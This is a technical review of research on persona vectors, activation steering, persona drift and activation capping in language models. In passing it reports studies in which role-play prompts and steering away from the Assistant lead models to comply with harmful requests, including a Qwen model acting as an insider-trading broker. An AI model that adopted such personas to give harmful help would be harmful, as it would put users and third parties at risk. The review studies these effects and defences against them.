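The first question is what the trait's name means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models. They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, described in words and measured with a scoring guide. They therefore assume that the vector stands for a disposition. They also compared different ways of eliciting the same persona. All produced vectors that could steer the model, but each brought out different facets of the persona.

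A trait's direction depends on what the trait is contrasted with, so a vector for "evil against harmless" can differ from one for "evil against neutral". Suppose activations have two numbers, the first for malice and the second for caution. Neutral answers lie at (0, 0) and evil ones at (4, 0). Answers written under an instruction to be harmless are full of warnings and lie at (0, 3). Evil minus neutral is (4, 0), but evil minus harmless is (4, −3), which is about 37 degrees away. Along the evil-minus-harmless direction, harmless answers project to −1.8 and neutral ones to 0. Removing the warnings from a harmless answer would therefore make it look more evil, although its malice hasn't changed.

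Many studies contrast a trait with its opposite, which affects comparisons between vectors. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracts vectors for both ends of each Big Five factor. Its prompts for "consistent" pair requests for traditional methods with requests for innovative ones. Swapping the two sides would give a reasonable set of prompts for "inventive", and a vector pointing in exactly the opposite direction. The paper reports strongly negative cosines between opposite traits, but these may largely reflect how the prompts were paired.

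Which model writes the prompts matters less. Feng and colleagues tried four models, and the resulting vectors scored between 8.93 and 9.60 out of 10 on a personality test described below. The strongest of the four, a Claude model, produced the highest score.

The judge's scores determine which answers count as examples. In *PERSONA*, three human experts rated 200 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of the usual judge, GPT-4.1-mini. This is good evidence that the judge's scores follow the scoring guide much as people's ratings do. But the experts used the same guide, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the guide measures the trait.

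Filtering can also let the subject of the questions into the vector. Suppose a model will write cruel answers about parking but not about bereavement. If researchers filter answers one by one, the remaining cruel answers will mostly be about parking, while the kind ones will cover both subjects. The difference between the averages will then partly reflect parking. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a vector for altruism, avoids this by keeping a pair of answers to the same question only if both pass. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) filters whole traits, keeping a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts produce scores 50 or more points apart. Its map therefore leaves out traits that the model cannot or will not act out.

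*Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from the average activation over the prompt, the average over the answer, and the activation at the last token of the prompt. Like most studies, it uses the average over the answer. This average weights every token equally, so it works well for impoliteness, because a rude tone can affect every sentence, but less well for sycophancy if the only sycophantic part of a long answer is a false "yes".

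Finally, researchers must choose a layer, and they often pick the one where steering works best. Feng and colleagues tested five layers of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B with the same multiplier. With the vector for "careless", answers scored 3.6, 9.0 and 15.6 out of 100 for carelessness at layers 5, 10 and 15, then 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. *Persona Matters* uses one layer about halfway through each model for all traits. In this Qwen model, that layer would be close to layer 15, where carelessness would have seemed much harder to induce than at layer 20.

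### An audit of 53 traits

Early studies covered only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the procedure to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits come from four areas: how a therapist behaves, general style and personality, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent.

For each trait, they measured a baseline score without steering and the average gain when they added 2.5 times the vector. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

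- Natural: the baseline is at least 70 out of 100, and steering adds at most 10 points.
- Steerable: the baseline is below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- Intractable: the baseline is below 70 and steering adds at most 10 points, or the procedure produces no usable vector.

| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
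|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The procedure gave no vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples when that word appeared in the system prompt. So failing to extract a direction for a trait does not show that the model lacks it.

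All nine agent traits, which include being resourceful, autonomous, curious and ethical, were natural in both models. The questions describe a situation and ask how the model would proceed, so the result is about the models' descriptions of how they would act, which might differ from how they act when carrying out a task.

A clinical psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of 17 therapist traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' defaults on 16 of them. The psychologist considered seven traits desirable, including all six natural ones, such as empathy and trustworthiness. The seventh was an exploratory stance, meaning open-ended questioning, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation but neither model showed strongly by default.

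The chance that six traits picked at random from the 17 would all be among the seven desirable ones is about 1 in 1,800, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But names such as "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing" already imply disapproval, so other psychologists would probably give similar verdicts. We mainly learn that, in the judge's view, both models behave by default like a considerate therapist.

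According to the audit's abstract, hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy had the largest steering gains. Hyperbole ranked first in both models, gaining 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss, but the rest of the ranking differed. Qwen's top five also included hallucination and impoliteness, while gpt-oss's also included sycophancy, playfulness and excessive validation.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. The scale partly guarantees this, because a trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points and counts as natural whatever effect its vector has. In gpt-oss, the "humorous" vector lowered the humour score by 27 points, yet the trait still fits the definition of natural. The baseline and the refusals were enough to predict the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. The map thus largely shows how the models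 behave without steering.

Subtracting the vector is a better test for default traits, since there is plenty of room for the score to fall. The audit did not do this systematically, but *PERSONA* did for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Trait | Vector subtracted once | No steering | Vector added once | Vector added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
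| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding the vectors for "dependable" and "calm" did almost nothing, but subtracting them reduced the scores by 25 and 41 points. An audit that only adds vectors would therefore miss the strong effect that a natural trait's vector can have.

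The audit has other weaknesses. The gpt-oss model scored its own answers as well as Qwen's. A check against GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model gave similar patterns, but covered only three traits. The audit also included no comparison with random vectors of the same length. This matters especially for hallucination, because a push in almost any direction might make a model less accurate. Changing the 10-point limit to 5 or 15 moved up to 10 traits per model to a different group.

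### Adding and subtracting traits

Feng and colleagues claim that their ten Big Five vectors can be added and subtracted to build a personality. They steered the model with combinations of vectors, then scored its answers to everyday scenarios based on a standard personality questionnaire. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

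In one test, the effects added up almost exactly. The model's carelessness score was 2.8 without steering. The "inventive" vector raised it by 0.7 and the "nervous" vector by 7.7. Adding both vectors gave 11.2, the sum of the three numbers. The inventiveness and nervousness scores were also within a point of what the corresponding vector produced alone.

They also report that personality scores rise in proportion to the multiplier, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. A high correlation is weak evidence of proportionality here. The four carelessness scores in the table above have a correlation of 0.93 with the multiplier, even though the score rises by 81 points when the vector is added once and by only 12 more when it is added again.

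The main benchmark, PersonalityBench, has about 90 questions per Big Five factor and adds the scores for a factor's two ends, so the maximum is 10. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the vectors averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for training the model further on examples of each personality. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, and a prompt with a fuller description of the trait scored 9.43, only slightly below the vectors.

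Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark of 800 dialogue turns in which a character's mood changes. Before each reply, the model predicts how far to raise or lower each Big Five factor, and the system adds the corresponding mix of vectors. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. The gains in informativeness were much smaller, and two of the six models did slightly worse with steering. The comparison was with unsteered replies, so it doesn't show whether telling the model which mood to adopt would have worked as well.

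The claim that the vectors are "approximately orthogonal", or nearly perpendicular, is hard to reconcile with the reported cosines. "Calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees, and "outgoing" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.64. Adding the "nervous" vector twice raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15. Feng and colleagues reply that such side effects are small and predictable, which is true in the cases they tested.

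The audit's results for combining traits were less favourable. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the same layer, each multiplied by 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed high while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20.

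| Types of trait in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Just over a third of the pairs combined well. The failures included pairs that seem to belong together, such as "angry" with "evil" and "evil" with "sarcastic". Destructive pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs, so similar directions do not guarantee that two traits will combine well.

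The two studies may disagree because they used different strengths. Feng and colleagues obtained their exact sum with each vector added once, whereas the audit added 2.5 times each vector. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one that is 1.4 times as long, and vectors that point in similar directions add up to an even longer one. Some pairs may therefore have failed because the combined vector was too strong. Repeating the audit at lower strengths would test this. For now, the evidence supports adding some Big Five vectors at moderate strength, but not the general claim that traits can be mixed.

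### Political views and personality

The vectors above give little evidence on whether a model represents different kinds of trait separately. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, using statements that particular kinds of people would or would not agree with. The statements covered five personality factors, five ethical theories and four political positions. The researchers ran them through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers, and took the activation at the last token.

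In all three models, matching and non-matching statements were furthest apart in the last third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the two groups grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. Much of that growth could reflect longer activation vectors. A more informative measure, which compares the distance between the groups with the spread within them, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect separation. Separation was clearest in Llama 3's last layer, while steering in *PERSONA* worked best at layer 20 of 28. The models differ, but this fits the Othello result that the best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it.

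Cintas and colleagues then looked for the entries of Llama 3's last-layer activation that had unusual values for each kind of statement. Of the 4,096 entries, 17.6% were unusual for all five ethical theories, 9.4% for all four political positions and 7.6% for all five personality factors. Each political position also had between 84 and 227 entries that no other position shared, compared with 15 to 57 for each ethical theory. When they compared whole topics, politics and personality overlapped in about 12% of their entries, and ethics and personality did not overlap.

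They conclude that politics and personality occupy fairly distinct regions. But these regions are sets of individual entries, which depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the residual stream. The counts therefore don't show that the directions for political and personality traits are perpendicular or independent. Some statements are about immigration and others about being quiet at parties, so the models may also be separating them by topic. The experiment recorded activations while the models read other people's opinions, and did not test whether the models would express those opinions themselves.

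## Whether trait directions are stable

Researchers compute a trait direction from one version of one model, using one set of prompts. If the direction stands for something lasting in the model, it should survive at least some changes to these conditions. But "stable" can mean four different things:

- Across training: a direction from an early version of a model still works in later versions.
- Across models: different models have matching directions.
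- Across wordings: different prompts for the same trait lead to the same direction, or at least to the same score.
- Within a conversation: the model's projection onto the direction stays about the same from one reply to the next.

A direction can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another.

### Across training

Chatbots are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model that continues text but doesn't act as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to answer users. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for trait directions throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at many points along the way. They used 17 checkpoints, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and studied four traits: evil,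 sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

Base models haven't learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex instead. One description made him cruel and another made him kind. The model then continued sentences about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's lost wallet, and the researchers took the difference of means as usual.

The first vectors come from a checkpoint at 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so there was nothing to average. The directions may therefore have formed earlier. At 21 billion tokens, adding the evil vector already led the model to write that Alex would kill business competitors.

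The traits appeared at different times. The evil vector was close to its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could extract it, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. They suggest this is because evil characters are common online and easy to imitate, whereas jokes require skills the base model was still learning. This is plausible, but with only four traits it remains a guess.

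They also tested two kinds of control vector at five checkpoints, with the same strength and layer as the real ones. The first kind pointed in an arbitrary direction. The second came from the same continuations as the real vector, but with the labels "shows the trait" and "doesn't show it" assigned at random. Neither kind had much effect on average, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. This is good evidence that the labels matter. But there were only three control vectors of each kind, and Luo and colleagues found that vectors made with random labels can point partly towards or away from the real one, so opposite effects could partly cancel in the average.

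Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chatbot, although later vectors generally had larger effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits its trait directions from pretraining. But the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine rose throughout pretraining, most quickly at the start.

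An early direction can still make the finished model more evil, even though its cosine with the final direction is only 0.3. A unit vector at that angle extends 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 perpendicular to it. To make the finished model more evil, the researchers added a vector 0.55 times as long as the average activation. An early vector of that length moves the activation along the final direction by only 0.165 times the average activation's length, as the final vector would at 30% of the strength. This small shared part may produce the whole effect. Alternatively, the perpendicular part may also promote evil, because the model has several directions that do so.

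Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the shared part from an early vector and steering with the remainder. They would also need to steer the finished chatbot with random vectors, since the controls covered only steering a checkpoint with its own vectors. The evidence so far shows that early and late vectors function similarly, but not that they are the same direction.

Part of the rotation may come from a change in what the model writes when asked to be evil. The researchers classified the continuations used to compute each vector and found that sadism (harm done for pleasure) became more common in the evil ones early in pretraining. Failing to address someone's problematic views directly became less common in the sycophantic ones. A vector computed from different behaviour should point in a somewhat different direction, even if the trait is still called by the same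 name.

Post-training made OLMo harder to steer with the vectors. Its developers first trained it to imitate example conversations. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and finally rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Imitation training reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell at the DPO stage, and the last stage made little further difference. DPO seems to weaken the model's response to these directions without removing them.

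The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mix of data. Its first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so the researchers can't confirm that directions form as early as they did in OLMo. Usable vectors existed at that checkpoint, and most steered the finished chatbot too. However, vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chatbot. The researchers used a smaller multiplier for evil than for the other traits, which might explain part of the difference, but the result still counts against a general rule that early directions survive post-training.

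*The Assistant Axis* found a much closer match between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. It compared the two versions' vectors for hundreds of roles, such as "poet" and "consultant", and the cosine was above 0.99 for every role. Both versions processed the same answers, which the chat version had written, whereas each checkpoint in the OLMo study wrote its own text. Two closely related models should have similar activations when they read identical text, so the high cosines are weaker evidence of stability than they would be if each version had written its own answers.

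Training can also rotate a direction in a model without removing the distinction it marks. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a model of 0.6 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The direction separated reasoning problems from questions about facts, so it doesn't represent a character trait. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. But a new probe still separated the two kinds of question with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.75% before the training.

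These findings are compatible because the second probe could use a new direction. Suppose the two kinds of question have average activations of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) before training, and (1, 2) and (−1, −2) afterwards. The direction between the averages has turned by 63 degrees, so its cosine with the old one is 0.45, but the distance between them has grown from 4 to about 4.5. Along the old direction, they are now only 2 apart. If activations of each kind have a standard deviation of 0.2, the old direction still separates them almost perfectly. If the standard deviation is 2, it separates them poorly. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the old direction still works. Nabi's results don't settle this either, because Nabi computed a new direction for each version of the model.

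The experiment covers one small model and one trained version of it. A classifier that used only the words in each question reached 96% accuracy, so the direction may partly track mathematical vocabulary. The result is still a good reason to check a direction again after further training.

### Across models

We can compare directions from two models by looking at what lies near each end. If "ghost" and "bard" lie near one end of both directions, and "reviewer" and "consultant" near the other, the two directions probably have something in common. We cannot use the cosine between them, because the models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates are unrelated.

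*The Assistant Axis* computed role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B using 275 human and non-human roles. Each role had five system prompts, and every model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The paper averaged the activations of full and partial performances separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

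They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They call the space spanned by these directions, or components, persona space. In Gemma, 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Hundreds of characters therefore differ mainly along a few directions, although the number varies a lot between models.

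To compare a component across models, the researchers took the cosine between it and every role vector, then calculated how strongly these values correlated between each pair of models:

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it seemed to run from informal roles, such as bartender, to systematic ones, such as theorist. The researchers found the third component hard to interpret. The models therefore share one main way of distinguishing characters, but the finer distinctions are much less consistent.

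They also averaged the activations from each model's ordinary answers, given as its default character, which they call the Assistant. On the first component, this average lay near one end of the range of roles, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, it lay well inside the range. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles.

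The Assistant Axis differs from the first component. Their cosine was at least 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, so they could be up to 45 degrees apart. The researchers recommend computing the axis by subtraction when studying other models, because the first component may not correspond to the Assistant in those models.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from Assistant answers and role-play, but treats it only as a scale for measuring changes, "not as a canonical or unique" direction for the Assistant. The paper also identifies a group of autoencoder latents that can move a model along the axis. These latents were most active when the model wrote stories, less active in role-play, and almost never active in Assistant answers, with two exceptions. An axis between the Assistant and role-play may therefore partly reflect the difference between giving advice and writing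 fiction, not only a difference in character.

Style could also explain the similarity between models. All three received the same roles, prompts and questions, and a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in style as well as character. Models that learned from similar text would probably all separate poetic prose from businesslike prose. The high correlations are good evidence that the models distinguish these answers in a similar way, but they don't show whether the models do so by character or by style.

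The default character also differed between models. Of 240 trait vectors, those closest to the Assistant included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. Two models can therefore both be at the Assistant end of the first component and still differ in other traits.

Big Five vectors also agree across models in some ways and differ in others. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared them in four models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. In every model, the vector for neuroticism pointed partly away from those for conscientiousness and extraversion, while those for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness tended to point the same way. But the average cosine between vectors for different factors was 0.215 and 0.146 in two Qwen3.5 models, compared with 0.090 and 0.078 in a Llama and a Gemma model. We therefore expect steering one factor to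 affect the others more in the Qwen models.

Persona space also explains less than half of the variance in activations during ordinary chats. *The Assistant Axis* measured 18,777 chatbot replies and found that the share was between 19.4% and 33.6%. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure.

### Across wordings and languages

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also computed three vectors for evil from the final OLMo base model, using descriptions of Alex for one, short dialogues in which he speaks for another, and stories about people who behave cruelly for the third. The cosine between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. The same was true in Apertus.

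The vectors mostly worked on each other's formats too. Averaged over tests in all three formats, the three vectors raised the evil score by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points from a baseline of about 1.6. The story vector raised the score on dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the dialogue vector did (18.8 points). The weakest effect was that of the dialogue vector on stories, an increase of 3.7 points that was not statistically significant.

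The choice of judge doesn't explain the large angles. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model produced vectors that had cosines of at least 0.92 with the old ones, as long as the format was the same. Changing the format of the examples rotated the vector far more than changing the judge did. The OLMo training result should be compared with this format effect, because the early and late evil vectors were far apart, but so were vectors from a single checkpoint when the examples took a different form.

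Changing the language can have a similarly large effect. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which a GPT model translated. The cosine between the English axis and each other language's axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

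Repeating the whole procedure showed how much the axis varies by chance. Two English runs had a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili runs a cosine of 0.886. If the true English and Swahili axes were identical, this much noise would lower their measured cosine only to about 0.93. The measured cosine between them was 0.378, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. Nobody checked the translations, so errors in them might explain some of it.

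Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include a component that the English one lacks, because Qwen's developer is Chinese and the model treats politically sensitive topics differently in Chinese. They had no access to the training data, so they couldn't test this.

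Despite these angles, the choice of axis had little effect on steering. In nine languages, the researchers steered the model away from the Assistant while it answered harmful requests. Using the language's own axis instead of the English one raised the share of answers that gave clear and useful help by 2.1 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but small next to the total effect of steering. As with OLMo, directions that are far apart can have similar effects.

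### A score from a position along the vector

A vector may rotate with the wording and still yield a stable score. This matters for personality tests, which researchers often give to language models. Small changes in the phrasing of a question can move the results a lot. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, propose to measure a trait by where the model's neutral behaviour lies between two extremes:

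1. The model answers questions under prompts that promote the trait, prompts that suppress it and neutral prompts. The researchers average the activations for each kind.
2. A judge rates the answers under the promoting and suppressing prompts from 0 to 100. The average ratings, s⁺ and s⁻, serve as anchors.
3. The researchers subtract the suppressing average from the promoting one to get the trait vector v, and from the neutral one to get a second vector, n.
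4. They compute how far along v the neutral average lies, c = (n · v)/(v · v), and limit the result to values between 0 and 1.
5. The score is s⁻ + c(s⁺ − s⁻).

For example, suppose the suppressing, neutral and promoting averages are (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 4). Then v is (4, 3), n is (2, 2), and c is 14/25 = 0.56. If the anchors are 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.56 × 80 = 54.8. Statisticians call this interpolation, which means estimating an unknown value from its position between two known ones.

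Ma and colleagues compared the method with two standard questionnaires, in which the model rates itself, and with a judge's ratings of its answers to open questions. They used ten versions of each test. The results for Qwen2.5 7B with varied questions were as follows, with the standard deviation across versions after each average:

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Interpolation |
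|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

Interpolation had the smallest standard deviation for every trait, though for agreeableness it was nearly tied with the judged answers. It was also the most stable method in tests on Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, and in a test that varied the role instructions instead of the questions.

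A stable score can be consistently wrong. A test that gave every model 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. For Llama 3 8B, interpolation put neuroticism at 32, while the judge gave the model's answers an average of 12. The judge rated what the model wrote, so 12 better describes the model's behaviour on those questions, unless the judge was mistaken.

One possible cause is that interpolation assumes the trait grows evenly from one anchor to the other. The steering results of Feng and colleagues suggest that this assumption can fail badly, since adding their "careless" vector once had most of the effect and adding it again had little more. If neuroticism also grows unevenly, staying low at first and then rising suddenly, a model could be a third of the way along the vector and still write answers that are hardly neurotic.

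Ma and colleagues say that the questionnaires measure prompted role play and that their own method is closer to the model's internal properties. But their anchors come from answers the model gave when they told it to show or avoid a trait, and its neutral position also depends on a prompt. They accept that the judge may bias the scores and that the neutral activation may not lie along the trait vector. Their main claim, that scores vary less between wordings, is more modest, and the experiments support it for these models and short exchanges.

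The result also doesn't show that the vectors themselves are stable. Each score is a position relative to its own anchors, so two sets of prompts could produce very different vectors and still both place the model halfway between their anchors.

### Within a conversation

The studies above test whether a direction or a score survives a change of model or prompts. We can also keep the direction fixed and track the model's projection onto it during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* did this using three other language models as simulated users. Each simulated user held 100 conversations with each tested model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns, and the researchers averaged the activations over each reply before projecting them onto the axis.

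In coding and writing conversations, the projections moved slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they fell much further towards the role-playing end. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users. The researchers call this movement persona drift.

The model's position along the direction seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, rather than on a slow slide that builds on itself, as the word "drift" suggests. The researchers turned each of 15,000 user messages into a vector representing its meaning and used it to predict the model's position in its next reply. These vectors accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

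Messages may strongly influence changes in position even though the second figure is low. Suppose the position depended entirely on the latest message. The change would then depend equally on the latest message and the one before it, so the latest could account for at most half of the variance in the change if the two were unrelated. It would account for even less if they were similar, as they usually are in a conversation on one topic. The two figures therefore fit a model whose position follows the conversation closely. They don't rule out some effect of earlier turns, because a user's latest message also reflects the earlier ones.

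Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. It moved away from that end when users described painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed it to say what its existence was like. It could also move back. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker for insider trading, and its projection was low from the start. The projection returned to the usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in about half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with earlier unethical requests.

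These results suggest a distinction between a direction and the model's position along it. The direction from role-play to the Assistant may persist until someone retrains the model, while the model's position changes from message to message. Similarly, a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work without the meaning of "talkative" changing. A single score for a model therefore describes it in only one kind of situation.

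The researchers computed the axis from single answers to a set list of questions, then used it throughout long conversations, which assumes that the direction stays fixed. If the axis differs between languages, it might also differ between a first answer and a fifteenth. A falling projection could then partly reflect a poor fit between the axis and the conversation. Recomputing the axis from late turns would test this.

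Coding doesn't always keep a model in character either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially and others very little, and neither the model family nor the amount of reasoning predicted how much. The changes were mostly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Compressing the conversation into a summary did not reliably undo them, but a single reminder of the intended role largely restored the Assistant's manner. These results come from judging the models' text, so they don't show whether activations moved along the Assistant Axis. The sessions were also far longer than 15 turns of coding help, which might explain the different result.

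### Activation capping

If the position varies while the direction stays fixed, developers can try to keep the position within a normal range. The researchers behind the Assistant Axis call their method activation capping. While the model runs, it replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the unit vector of the Assistant Axis at that layer and τ is a threshold. If the projection h · v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Despite the name, this sets a floor under the projection.

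For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 2. The activation (2, −1) projects to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is 1.6 below τ. Adding 1.6 times v gives (2.96, 0.28), which projects to 2. An activation that projects to 3 doesn't change. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount, even though the second is already above τ.

The researchers calculated projections for 912,000 answers, some given as the default Assistant and others in various roles. Setting the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of these projections gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each network. They did not report results for Gemma.

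Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved performance slightly.

Without capping, between 65% and 89% of answers were harmful, depending on the model. Cutting the lower rate by 60% would still leave about one answer in four harmful. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones. And the benchmarks don't test fiction or role-play, which users may legitimately want and which capping seems most likely to affect.

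A threshold that suits one situation may not suit another. Yoo and colleagues projected Qwen's default activations in 31 languages onto the English axis, and only the English average lay above the English threshold. Capping at that threshold would therefore change the model's ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least text on the web. The low projections might mean that the model is less firmly an assistant in those languages. But the Swahili axis points in a very different direction from the English one, so a low projection for Swahili could also mean that the English axis is the wrong scale for that language.

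## What steering proves and does not prove

Capping and steering both change a model's behaviour by changing its activations. Researchers often take such changes as evidence about what the direction is. The usual argument runs:

1. Adding the direction makes the model show the trait.
2. Adding a random direction of equal length doesn't.
3. So the direction is the model's representation of the trait.

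The first two steps are experimental results that hold on average for many traits. The third is an inference, and it fails if other directions could pass the same two tests.

### How reliably steering works

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality or views. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. They subtracted the model's score for the non-matching answer from its score for the matching one, and measured how this difference changed as they added more of the steering vector. The effect varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several datasets, the vector made the matching answer less likely for almost half of the questions.

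Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran similar tests on Llama 2 with 36 datasets and seven kinds of prompt for computing the vector. Steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way depending on the kind of prompt, and between 3% and 50% depending on the dataset. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that the share was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six datasets where steering worked best. For the six worst it was about half, which is what we would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

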